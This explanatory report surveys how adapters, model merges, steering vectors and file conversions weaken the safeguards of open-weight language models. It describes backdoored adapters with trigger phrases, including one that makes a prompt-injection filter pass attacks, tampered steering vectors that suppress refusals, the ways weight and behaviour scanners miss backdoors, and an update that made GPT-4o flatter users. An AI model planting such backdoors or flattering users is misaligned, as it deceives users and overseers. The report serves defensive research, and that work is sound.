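# How adapters, merges, calibration sets, distillation data and configuration files can weaken the safeguards of open-weight models

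## The files around an open-weight model and what they can change

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers a model learns in training, and in a language model they determine what text it produces for a given input. Publishing the weights lets a hospital run the model on its own machines and lets a researcher study its internals, but the developer can no longer control later changes. People compress the weights to fit a laptop, fine-tune them (train them further on new examples) or mix them with the weights of other models. They then share the results, often with edited versions of the small files that a program needs to load the model. A secondary artifact is any file or dataset, other than the developer's original weights, that shapes how the model behaves or loads. Some secondary artifacts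 weaken the model's safeguards, which can happen unintentionally.

Many of these files are shared through hubs, sites that host models, datasets and related files. The main one is Hugging Face, which by September 2026 had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Huang heads the chipmaker Nvidia, which has agreed to buy the hub for $12.93 billion. Ownership matters for safeguards because the owner sets the rules on what the hub hosts and scans for. The sale has not closed and still needs clearance from regulators. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026), published on 4 December, gives the first half of 2027 as the target, as *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (Tech.eu, 2026) did in September. The US Justice Department is asking whether owning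 the hub would give Nvidia control of a main channel through which AI reaches its users, according to a Reuters story relayed in October by Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Huang promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder.

Modified models far outnumber original ones. In its *Gemma 4* announcement, Google reported more than 100,000 variants of its Gemma models and over 400 million downloads since the first generation. Other developers must have made almost all of those variants.

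### From the developer's release to a running program

The download for *gpt-oss-20b*, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, consists mostly of weights. In the hub's file listing, they fill three files of between 4 and 5 GB each, close to 14 GB in total. The other files that a program needs are small by comparison. The tokenizer is 27.9 MB, the chat template 16.7 kB and the main configuration file 1.81 kB. The file of generation settings is 177 bytes, about the length of one long sentence.

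A program that loads the model first reads the configuration file, config.json, which describes the model's architecture. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that the program must rebuild this architecture before it can load any weights. If the file is missing or inconsistent, the model often fails to start, even if its weights are good. The tokenizer then splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a number, because the model computes only with numbers. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. *Stemma* (2026) points out that some templates add a default system message, a standing instruction on how to behave, when the user has not written one. The generation settings control how the model writes its reply, including where it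 stops.

These small files also change after release. OpenAI revised the chat template soon after publishing the model, and some weeks later edited the generation settings so that the model would stop at a marker connected with tool calls. It did not change the weight files, so two people who downloaded the model a month apart may have identical weights and still see different behaviour.

Many users skip the developer's own upload and download a copy that a volunteer or company has quantized, meaning stored at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. Copies for home computers often come as GGUF, which Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes as a single file holding the model's metadata and its tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the weights). The tokenizer and chat template are usually in the same file. The user therefore gets whichever version of each part the person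 who converted the model had available or chose to include, and the developer's later corrections don't reach the copy until someone rebuilds it. Some quantization methods also use a calibration set, sample texts picked by whoever makes the copy, to decide which weights to preserve most precisely.

The user may then add an adapter, a small set of weight changes applied on top of a base model, most often in the LoRA format. An example in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the manual for a widely used adapter library, consists of two files, and the one with the trained weights is 6.3 MB. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* explains that this file contains only the adapter's own parameters, so the adapter can't work without the base model. A user or publisher can also fold an adapter permanently into the base weights. This produces an ordinary full-sized model with no separate adapter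 file, and the library can no longer switch the adapter off.

Two other secondary artifacts, merge recipes and distillation data, shape the model before anyone uploads it. A merge recipe is a list of models and the mixing weights used to combine them into one model without training. Distillation data are outputs of one model that someone uses to train another. A person who downloads the finished model receives only the resulting weights and has to rely on the publisher's description to know whether either artifact was used.

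### What a safeguard is, and where it sits

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from harmful behaviour. In an open-weight model, the main safeguards are trained refusals and resistance to hidden instructions. For example, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse certain unsafe requests and to withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to talk a model out of its refusals) and prompt injections (instructions slipped into material that the model reads). It also filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons and similar dangers, out of the text used for the first stage of training, and cut the share of several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports safety tests for disallowed content, jailbreaks and instruction hierarchy (whether the model gives the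 right instructions priority when they conflict). Those results apply to the model as OpenAI tested it and may not hold for a quantized copy with a third party's adapter added.

Training a model to refuse requests leaves the relevant knowledge in the model, whereas filtering its training data is an attempt to keep that knowledge out. The evidence on filtering is mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing whole fields of science or engineering can make a safeguard more durable, but that filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. It also notes that one version of filtering proved ineffective on gpt-oss. Refusals are easier to undo than filtering because they depend on the same weights that an adapter, a merge or further training alters. The researchers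 judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make this laborious.

The operator of a hosted service has more ways to add safeguards, because it keeps the weights on its own servers and every request and reply passes through software it controls. It can filter both the requests and the replies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes one such filter, itself an open-weight model, which classifies text according to a written policy. Filters of this sort make mistakes, so hosted services are not fully secure either. When OpenAI gave the larger version of its model several policies at once, the model got every label right for 46.3% of the texts. This is a strict measure, since one wrong label makes the whole text count as a failure.

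Anyone who downloads a model can install the same filter, but can also delete it, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. The operator of a hosted service can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version, but these controls don't apply to downloaded copies. In April 2025 OpenAI returned its hosted model GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of the model above, because deleting it from the hub would leave all the existing copies working. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

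### Changed behaviour and hostile code

Reports about unsafe model files often mix two harms. A file can change what the model outputs or does, and it can run hostile code on the computer that loads it. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) put tampered weights, malicious adapters, manipulated tokenizers and unsafe model code in one row of a table, and list both hidden triggers and remote code execution among the risks. They describe the table as a security checklist, and the grouping is reasonable for that purpose, but it is confusing for readers trying to understand safeguards because it combines the two harms.

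A downloaded file that installs a password-stealing program is a serious problem for the computer's owner, but the model may still refuse dangerous requests as before. A different file could remove that safeguard by making the model answer those requests, without harming the computer. Hostile code could also tamper with the model once the code is running, but it doesn't have to, so only a harmful change in behaviour always means that the model's safeguards have weakened.

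The remedies also differ, as file formats show. Older adapter files use pickle, a way of storing Python objects that can execute code when a program opens the file. Hugging Face recommends the safetensors format as the secure alternative and says that both formats hold the same parameters and are interchangeable. Converting a file to safetensors therefore removes the danger from pickle but leaves every weight unchanged, including any that somebody altered to suppress refusals. Similarly, a clean result from a hub's malware scan does not rule out altered weights.

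The word "backdoor" adds to the confusion because in computer security it usually means a concealed way into a machine. In a model, it means hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by whoever planted it, and no one has to break into the computer. A backdoored model can pass every routine test because the testers do not know the condition and are unlikely to trigger it by accident.

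Researchers usually express the strength of a backdoor, or the weakness of a refusal, as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the unwanted behaviour occurs. If a model gives harmful answers to 30 out of 100 dangerous requests, the rate is 30%. This number means little without the unmodified model's rate on the same requests, since the modification weakened the model much less if that rate was 25% than if it was 2%. The rate also depends on the test cases. For a backdoor, researchers count only cases in which the hidden condition holds, so a model with a rate of 95% can still behave well for nearly everyone.

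### Three ways in which safeguards weaken

Incidental loss is the unintended weakening of a model's safeguards. For example, a shop might fine-tune a model on its own polite customer emails and make it better at answering customers but worse at refusing dangerous requests. Very likely nobody checks for this, because nothing in the emails looked unsafe. Casper and colleagues include such benign fine-tuning among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in relatively safe models.

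In covert degradation, someone weakens a safeguard and hides the change from the user. For example, an adapter might tidy up meeting notes as described but also, under a condition its maker chose, obey instructions that the original model would have ignored. The attacker may also be someone other than the adapter's maker. Natanzi and Tang distinguish an adversary who supplies adapters or training data from one who tampers with files that other people made, such as tokenizers and software packages. Knowing and trusting an author gives a user some protection against a malicious author, but not against someone who tampers with files further along the supply chain.

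In open removal, the publisher advertises the weakened safeguards. For example, a hobbyist tired of a model refusing to write violent scenes for a crime novel downloads a version accurately labelled as having no refusals.

These cases differ in who knows about the weakened safeguards, and that can change as a file is passed on. When someone merges an openly unrestricted model into a new one without telling the next user, the loss of safeguards is incidental if they forgot and covert degradation if they hid it deliberately, even though the weights may be identical.

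### Levels of evidence

The evidence for claims about these files varies widely in strength. A danger is "seen in the wild" if someone found the file or its effects outside a laboratory, for instance on a public hub. It is "shown in experiment" if researchers prepared the file themselves and measured what it did, and "only argued" if the claim rests only on reasoning about how the file works.

People openly remove safeguards from open-weight models in practice. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and others tuned for malicious tasks. Their evidence that benign fine-tuning can weaken safeguards comes from experiments. They also observe that long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor, but this does not establish that anyone has done so. The table by Natanzi and Tang does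 not separate dangers seen in practice from those shown in experiments or only known to be possible, so an entry there is a reason to consider a danger but little evidence of how often it occurs.

The levels do not form a simple ranking, because each leaves different questions open. A file found on a hub proves that somebody uploaded it, but not that anyone used it or came to harm. An experiment can measure an attack's success rate precisely without showing whether a real attacker could get the file onto anyone's computer. Open removal is also easier to find than covert degradation. Publishers who openly remove safeguards say so in the title, so anyone can count their models by searching, while a competent covert change looks like any other file. A scarcity of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for covert degradation than for open removal.

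## Adapters

Adapters are among the easiest secondary artifacts to make and share. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) file holds a compact correction to some of the model's weight matrices. The file's small size is a poor guide to what it can change.

### How LoRA changes the weights

Each layer of a language model contains several weight matrices, grids of numbers that transform the vector (the list of numbers) representing the text so far. Ordinary fine-tuning may adjust every entry of every matrix. LoRA freezes each base matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the program adds to it:

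W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of rows in A and of columns in B. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. The program multiplies BA by α/r before adding it, so if α is twice r, it adds 2BA.

A base matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 entries and fills 33.6 MB at two bytes each. At rank 16, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16. Together they have 131,072 entries, 1/128 as many as the base matrix, and fill about 262 kB. A model with 32 layers and four such matrices per layer has 128 of them, so an adapter that corrects them all takes up as much space as one base matrix. Some adapters correct more matrices. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that changed seven matrices in each of 28 layers of a small Qwen model, 196 in all.

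The product BA is again a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the small file can alter every entry of the large one. The rank limits how varied the changes can be. When a vector enters the layer, A reduces it to 16 numbers, each measuring how far the vector points in one direction. B then uses those numbers to set how far the layer's output moves along each of 16 directions. An adapter therefore can't make thousands of unrelated changes to a matrix, but the rank doesn't limit how strong training can make the few it does make.

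Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in the chat models they studied depended on a single direction in the model's internal activity, and that removing this direction stopped the models from refusing. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) builds on that finding. If the finding holds for a given model, a correction with 16 directions per matrix has more than enough directions to change refusals. The adapter doesn't have to supply dangerous knowledge, since the base model still has it.

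### Harmless training data and lost refusals

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning Llama 2 chat models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data, with no harmful examples, made them more likely to answer dangerous requests. This is probably because fine-tuning only trains a model to match the examples. If every example shows a helpful answer, nothing in the data reinforces refusal, and the updates may overwrite part of what the model had learned about refusing.

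LoRA's design does not prevent this problem. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis behind SaLoRA, a safer variant of LoRA. The analysis found that ordinary LoRA training noticeably changes a model's internal representations of harmful prompts, because the updates overlap with the parts of the weights that matter for safety.

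The survey's own results for two newer models are more reassuring, because training on harmless data did not weaken refusals in either. Li and colleagues trained adapters on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, and then put 100 harmful queries to each model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 82% before training and 95% after. Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 100% to 99%, which is no real change.

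The test was narrow, with one dataset, a single pass through the data and two small models that were already a year or two old. It counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", which doesn't show whether an answer without such a phrase was harmful. It does show that the 2023 result does not always hold. Whether a well-meaning user's fine-tuning makes a model refuse less often probably depends on the model, the data and how intensive the training is. The only way to find out is to give the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

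Two further results from the survey show how far refusals can fall under worse conditions. When Li and colleagues deliberately overfitted the same two models on a handful of harmless question-and-answer pairs, refusals fell from 74% to 6% in Llama and from 100% to 22% in Qwen. That experiment changed all the weights and was designed to do damage, so it is poor evidence about ordinary adapters, but it shows that reading through the training data can't establish that the resulting model is safe. In the other experiment, which added a small share of openly harmful examples to the Alpaca data, the models with ordinary LoRA adapters refused only 4% and 6% of harmful queries, so an adapter file of the usual size is evidently large enough to remove nearly all refusals.

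Some defences help people who train adapters keep the model's refusals. SaLoRA adds a fixed module that confines the updates to directions that don't disturb the model's safety features. With harmless data, it kept refusals at 99% in both models. With the harmful examples mixed in, refusals fell to 16% and 12%, which is better than ordinary LoRA but far from safe. Safe LoRA instead repairs an adapter after training. It compares the model's base version with its safety-trained version to estimate the direction in the weights that corresponds to safety training, then corrects each adapter layer that strays too far from it. This takes no extra data or training, but it needs both versions of the model, and developers don't always publish both.

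### Backdoored adapters

Lelle built backdoored adapters that each turned a general model into a safeguard, a filter that labels incoming text as a prompt injection or as benign. The backdoor made the filter label injections as benign whenever a chosen phrase appeared.

On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, when the trigger phrase was present, a clean adapter missed one of 60 test injections (1.7%) and a fully backdoored one missed all 60. Both were 95.7% accurate on ordinary text, so someone who checked the filter only against a standard test set would have had no reason to prefer either. Poisoned examples made up only a few percent of the training data.

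A larger base model gave no protection. With the same number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 96% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 31% on the 1.5B version. Results varied more on Llama 3.2 1B, where three backdoored adapters averaged 71% but one reached only about 30%. A second, very different trigger phrase averaged 79% on the 1.5B Qwen model. Halving the adapter's rank from 16 to 8 cut the rate from 100% to 53% without changing ordinary accuracy, so the smaller adapter still carried the backdoor, but less reliably.

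Lelle tested one classification task with a small dataset and did not test refusals. The survey has more direct evidence on refusals. Li and colleagues reproduced an earlier attack by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that works on a quantized base model. They then gave each model 50 harmful instructions. Both models refused all of them without the hidden condition, but with it Llama failed to refuse 82% and Qwen 56%. After further safety training, the rate was 6% for Qwen and 88% for Llama, so a user can't know in advance whether this remedy will work.

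In another of the survey's experiments, combining a backdoored adapter with an ordinary task adapter cut Qwen3-4B-Instruct's refusal rate from 98–99% to 9–10%, while its accuracy on a reading-comprehension test fell by about one percentage point. The corresponding Llama result is not very informative, because that model refused only 0–2% of the test requests to begin with. Li and colleagues attribute this low rate to weak safety training, but that is hard to reconcile with the refusal rates of 74% and 82% they measured for the same model elsewhere. The choice of test requests may be responsible.

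Training an adapter doesn't always produce a working backdoor. When Li and colleagues tried to reproduce a backdoor in agents that operate a computer, LoRA did not work well on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, so they had to train all the weights. But in image generation, *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a backdoored adapter with an attack success rate of 99.8%.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

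A hub screening adapters for backdoors doesn't know which trigger phrase to test or what misbehaviour to look for. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by examining the adapter's weights without running the model. They reason that a backdoor is usually a simple rule linking one cue to one response, and that such a rule should dominate a few directions in the weight update.

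Any matrix can act as a set of separate directions, each with a strength known as its singular value. A rank-16 update has at most 16 singular values above zero, written σ₁ to σ₁₆ from largest to smallest. At one chosen layer, the method takes the updates to the four matrices of the attention mechanism (the part of the layer that relates words to one another) and computes five statistics for each:

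- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the overall size of the update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries;
- the concentration, E = σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σ₁₆), the largest direction's share of the total strength;
- the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each direction's share of the total, which is high when the strength is spread evenly;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme compared with the rest.

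If all 16 directions are equally strong, E is 1/16, or about 0.06, and H is ln 16, or about 2.77. If one direction holds half the total strength and the other 15 share the rest equally, E rises to 0.5 and H falls to about 2.05. The researchers expected backdoored adapters to be closer to the second pattern.

Four of the statistics need only the singular values, which take little compute to obtain. The method splits B into a matrix of perpendicular columns and a 16 by 16 factor, and does the same with the transpose of A. Multiplying the first 16 by 16 factor by the transpose of the second gives a matrix with the same non-zero singular values as the full 4,096 by 4,096 update. Only the kurtosis requires the full update.

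Four matrices with five statistics each give 20 numbers per adapter. The researchers put these on a common scale and fitted a logistic regression, which weights the numbers and turns their sum into a score between 0 and 1. They built a separate detector this way for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, calibrating each on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. They then tested each detector on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters not used in calibration. All three detectors labelled every adapter correctly.

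No single statistic reliably separated backdoored adapters from clean ones across all the models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured each statistic by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Averaged over the four matrices, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.98. The best statistic was concentration for Qwen, entropy for Gemma and kurtosis for Llama. Defenders therefore can't simply reuse one model family's detector on another, and they need a labelled collection of adapters for every new base model.

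The perfect score is also partly due to how the detector was tested. The unseen backdoored adapters used the same two types of trigger as the calibration adapters, and the clean ones came from datasets that were already in the calibration set. All of them had the same rank and changed the same layer, whereas adapters on a hub vary widely. The researchers assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and they leave open how well it would work against one who does. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier weight-based detector, PEFTGuard, had nearly perfect accuracy on a benchmark of 13,300 adapters but caught none of the adapters from a later attack.

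A scan that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%. Lelle says hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of community adapters. Even at a rate of 1%, a scan of 200,000 adapters would flag about 2,000 harmless ones, and someone would have to examine every flagged adapter to find any real backdoors.

Lelle also tried weight-based detection, with less encouraging results. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the variation in update size across the 196 corrected matrices perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from 4 clean ones. Measures of how concentrated the updates were in a few directions, similar to those described above, did little better than chance. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC for variation in update size dropped to 0.645 because the random starting values used in training affected update size more than the backdoor did. More clean adapters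 would not have helped, since their range already covered most of the backdoored ones. A different statistic worked on Llama 3.2 1B, but that test included only three adapters of each kind.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different tasks and adapters, and a weighted combination of 20 numbers can succeed where each number alone fails. But thresholds don't transfer well. Lelle's limit for rank-16 adapters, applied to other ranks on the same model, missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The adapter's configuration file lists the rank, so a scanner could allow for it if someone has built a baseline from clean adapters of that rank for that model.

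### Looking for a backdoor in the behaviour

The alternative is to run the adapter and see whether odd inputs change its answers. Lelle put each of 21 phrases in front of each of 60 test injections and recorded how often the filter then called the text benign. This takes 1,260 runs per adapter, while the weight statistic takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. Lelle summarised the results with the average rate over all phrases and the gap between the most effective phrase's rate and that average. Both were close to zero in a clean adapter. In a fully backdoored one, the most effective phrase got every injection called benign, the average was 0.30 and the gap was 0.70.

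When the phrases included something similar to the real trigger, but not the trigger itself, either figure flagged all 30 backdoored adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and none of the 4 clean ones. Without any similar phrase, the gap caught 25 of the 30 and the average caught 26. The missed adapters all had backdoors that worked only some of the time. Unlike the limits for the weights, these limits also worked on other models. They flagged all six backdoored adapters tried on Qwen 2.5 7B and all three on Llama 3.2 1B, and did not flag the one clean adapter tried on each.

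Behavioural testing worked poorly with the second trigger phrase. When the test phrases included nothing similar to it, the gap was 0.029 for a clean adapter and 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 for three backdoored ones, so it could not tell them apart. The average did somewhat better and caught two of the three. On a fuller set of phrases, the clean adapter also reached a gap of 0.031, above the limit of 0.025 that had produced no false alarms earlier. A user who applied that limit would have rejected a harmless file, as one might expect of a limit set with only four clean adapters.

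A tester can't easily cover the likely trigger phrases by guessing. The models tended to react to part of the trigger, and that part differed between models even when they were trained on identical data. The Qwen adapters responded mainly to a rare term in the phrase and the Llama adapters to a common word. A chat assistant is also harder to test than a filter with two possible answers, because the tester must decide what counts as misbehaviour. Tests on the full-precision model can miss adapters that misbehave only on compressed models.

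Defenders who check inputs while the model is in use don't have to guess the trigger phrase, because an attacker's message will contain it. Li and colleagues describe a method, BEAT, that joins each incoming message to a harmful request the model normally refuses. If the model then refuses that request much less often, the message probably contains a trigger. BEAT needs no access to the weights and detected almost all attacks in its developers' tests, though it was less reliable for some kinds of trigger. It requires extra runs of the model for every message, which a company may accept more readily than a person using a laptop.

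### Steering vectors

People also share steering vectors, which are smaller files that change a model's internal activity while it runs but leave its weights unchanged. To make one, someone collects pairs of texts with and without some trait, such as answering in Spanish, and records the model's activity at one layer for each text. The vector is the average activity for the texts with the trait minus the average for those without it. A program adds a multiple of the vector to the activity at that layer when the model processes a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and takes up about 8 kB. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, accepts downloaded vectors, and some are available on Hugging Face.

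Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that tampering with the example texts can produce a vector that still works as advertised but also suppresses refusals. With these vectors, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to between 20% and 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with untampered vectors. Recomputing the vector from the published texts didn't expose the problem, because the vector had been correctly calculated from altered texts. An AI reviewer flagged only 17 of the 960 altered texts.

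Repairing the vector worked much better. The user estimates the refusal direction by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts, then subtracts the part of the downloaded vector that lies along that direction. On average, this closed about 82% of the gap in harmful answers between the tampered and untampered vectors, and it changed how often the model showed the advertised trait by at most 9 percentage points. A related check rejects vectors that point too far along the refusal direction. An attacker who planned around this check recovered less than a tenth of the lost effect, though the researchers tested this on only one combination of model and trait.

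### Evidence from outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents a covertly harmful language-model adapter in the wild. The researchers trained the backdoored adapters themselves, so the studies show the danger only in experiments. The studies do establish that attackers have an opportunity, because anyone can upload an adapter and users often install one after only a quick check that it does its job.

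The search for malicious adapters has also been limited so far. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues propose using their detector to screen whole hubs, but they report results only for adapters they made themselves. Lelle's results are also limited to adapters made for the study. PEFTGuard was tested on 13,300 adapters from a benchmark that its developers built. Scanning a real hub would require clean baselines for many base models and adapter ranks, and someone would still have to find a flagged adapter's trigger before anyone could call it malicious.

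## Merge recipes

Merging is only arithmetic on the weights of several fine-tuned models, so a hobbyist can do it on an ordinary computer. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of thousands of merges on public hubs. Merged models have also reached the top of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026). The leaderboard ranked models on abilities such as knowledge and reasoning, so a merge could do well without anyone checking whether it still refused dangerous requests.

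### The arithmetic

A merge usually starts from one base model and two or more models that people fine-tuned from it. Subtracting the base's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights leaves only what the fine-tuning changed, which researchers call a task vector. The merging program multiplies each task vector by a mixing weight λ and adds the results to the base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁(θ₁ − θ_base) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ_base) + …

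Here θ stands for all of a model's parameters. Suppose a maths model and a law model share a base model, each has only four parameters, and both get a mixing weight of one half.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Maths model | 1.20 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Law model | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Maths change | +0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
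| Law change | 0 | +0.20 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Half of each, added | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Merged model | 1.10 | −0.40 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The mixing weights add up to 1, so the base cancels out and the result is the plain average of the two models. If both weights were 1, the merged parameters would be 1.20, −0.30, 0.50 and 0.80, and the choice of base would matter. Only the maths training changed parameter 1, and the merge keeps half of that change. The two changes to parameter 4 cancel, so it keeps the base's value.

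Averaging works because models fine-tuned from the same base stay close together. Song and Zheng give a bound for the halfway point between two models. Its loss, a measure of error, exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models' weights and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance therefore cuts the maximum excess to a quarter. Models trained separately from scratch are usually far apart and have their internal units in unrelated orders, so averaging them tends to destroy what both have learned. The bound applies only to the loss being measured, so a merged model with a low error on maths problems may still give many harmful answers.

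Several common variants handle conflicting changes differently. SLERP follows an arc between two models instead of a straight line. TIES discards the smallest changes, picks the sign with the greater total strength for each parameter, and averages only the changes with that sign. On parameter 3 above, it would keep the law model's +0.40 and drop the maths model's −0.10. DARE deletes a random share of each model's changes and enlarges the remaining ones to compensate, so if it deletes half, it doubles the rest. KnOTS, one of the methods Li, Zhang and colleagues tested in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), first expresses all the changes in a shared set of directions and then applies another merging method.

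### Why the mixing weights don't predict refusals

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) equally merged a model that refuses 88% of jailbreaks with one that refuses 1%, and got refusal rates between 81% and 85%. If refusal rates mixed in proportion to the merge weights, the result would be about 44%.

Researchers trained one version of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to refuse jailbreaks and another to grade how harmful medical questions are. They merged the two at equal weights by plain averaging, SLERP, TIES and a combination of DARE and TIES. Then they retrained the refusing model on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000 and repeated the merges. The retrained model still refused 77% of jailbreaks on its own, but the merges now refused 59% with plain averaging, 69% with TIES and only 29% with DARE and TIES combined. In all, the equal-weight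 merges refused between 29% and 85% of jailbreaks.

The main reason seems to be the size of the changes. In the first round, training on refusals had changed each layer four to five times as much as training on grading, so half of the larger change still outweighed half of the smaller one. Grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 13%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four grades. The merges also refused 19–27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original Gemma model. Choudhary and colleagues caution that the retrained model was weaker at refusing and also had smaller changes, so their experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes. They also tested only one small model.

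The choice of base also affects whether refusals survive a merge. A chat model that already has safety training keeps its refusals unless the added changes disturb them. If the base is the raw pretrained model, the refusals are part of the added changes, so a low mixing weight weakens them along with everything else in those changes.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured a simple case of this by mixing instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their own pretrained bases. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell as the base's share grew and levelled off at about the base's own level, roughly 43–60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, since the base is already public and the merged model is at least as safe as the base. That is a reasonable argument about what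 an attacker could obtain, but it doesn't address the risk to a user who expects the merged model to behave as safely as the instruction-tuned one.

So the only way to know how often a merged model refuses is to test it.

### Merges with and without a misaligned ingredient

In "Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch" (2024), Hasan Hammoud and colleagues reported that a single misaligned model, one that answers requests it should refuse, can pass its harmful behaviour on to the merged model.

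A measurement from August 2026 seems to point the other way. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six safety-trained chat models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families, each on five harmless datasets covering general instructions, coding and maths. They merged the five resulting versions of each model in all ten possible pairs and gave the merges harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection, without any jailbreak. The average rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.0 for the two Llama 2 models to 0.04 for DeepSeek and Gemma. The paper doesn't state whether these are fractions or percentages, but even as fractions they are at most 4%.

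The two findings are compatible because the merged models differed. Hammoud and colleagues included a model without proper safeguards, whereas every model used in the 2026 baseline refused nearly all harmful requests before merging. Each pair in the baseline also came from the same safety-trained chat model and had gone through only one pass of further training. The two models probably still shared most of whatever produced their refusals, so averaging them would have changed it little.

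The tests differed as well. Hammoud and colleagues labeled the answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, while Zhe and colleagues used the classifier from a benchmark called HarmBench. AdvBench also appears to be an easy test for chat models. Ma and colleagues found that, before any merging, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 17% of HarmBench's own requests and Qwen 2.5 7B to 20%. A merge with a rate near zero on AdvBench may therefore do worse on harder requests.

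Ma and colleagues built 120 merges by combining each of three base models with either a maths adapter or a public model with its refusals removed, using four merging methods and five mixing weights. They tested the merges on 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed that it was.

Merging in the maths ingredient probably left Qwen and Llama about as safe as the originals. Their measured rates of harmful answers fell to as low as 9% and 7% respectively, but this was largely due to a scoring error involving requests for copyrighted text. With the ingredient that lacked refusals, harmful answers rose steadily with its mixing weight, to 61% in Qwen and 54% in Llama. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 48% of requests before merging, and both ingredients raised that rate, to between 51% and 65%. Even a harmless ingredient can therefore do some damage if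 the base model has weak safeguards.

The merging method made almost no difference in this experiment. The four methods' results were within 3.5 percentage points of each other, whereas Choudhary and colleagues had found gaps of up to 40 points. A likely explanation is that Ma and colleagues added one ingredient at a time, so there were no competing changes to reconcile.

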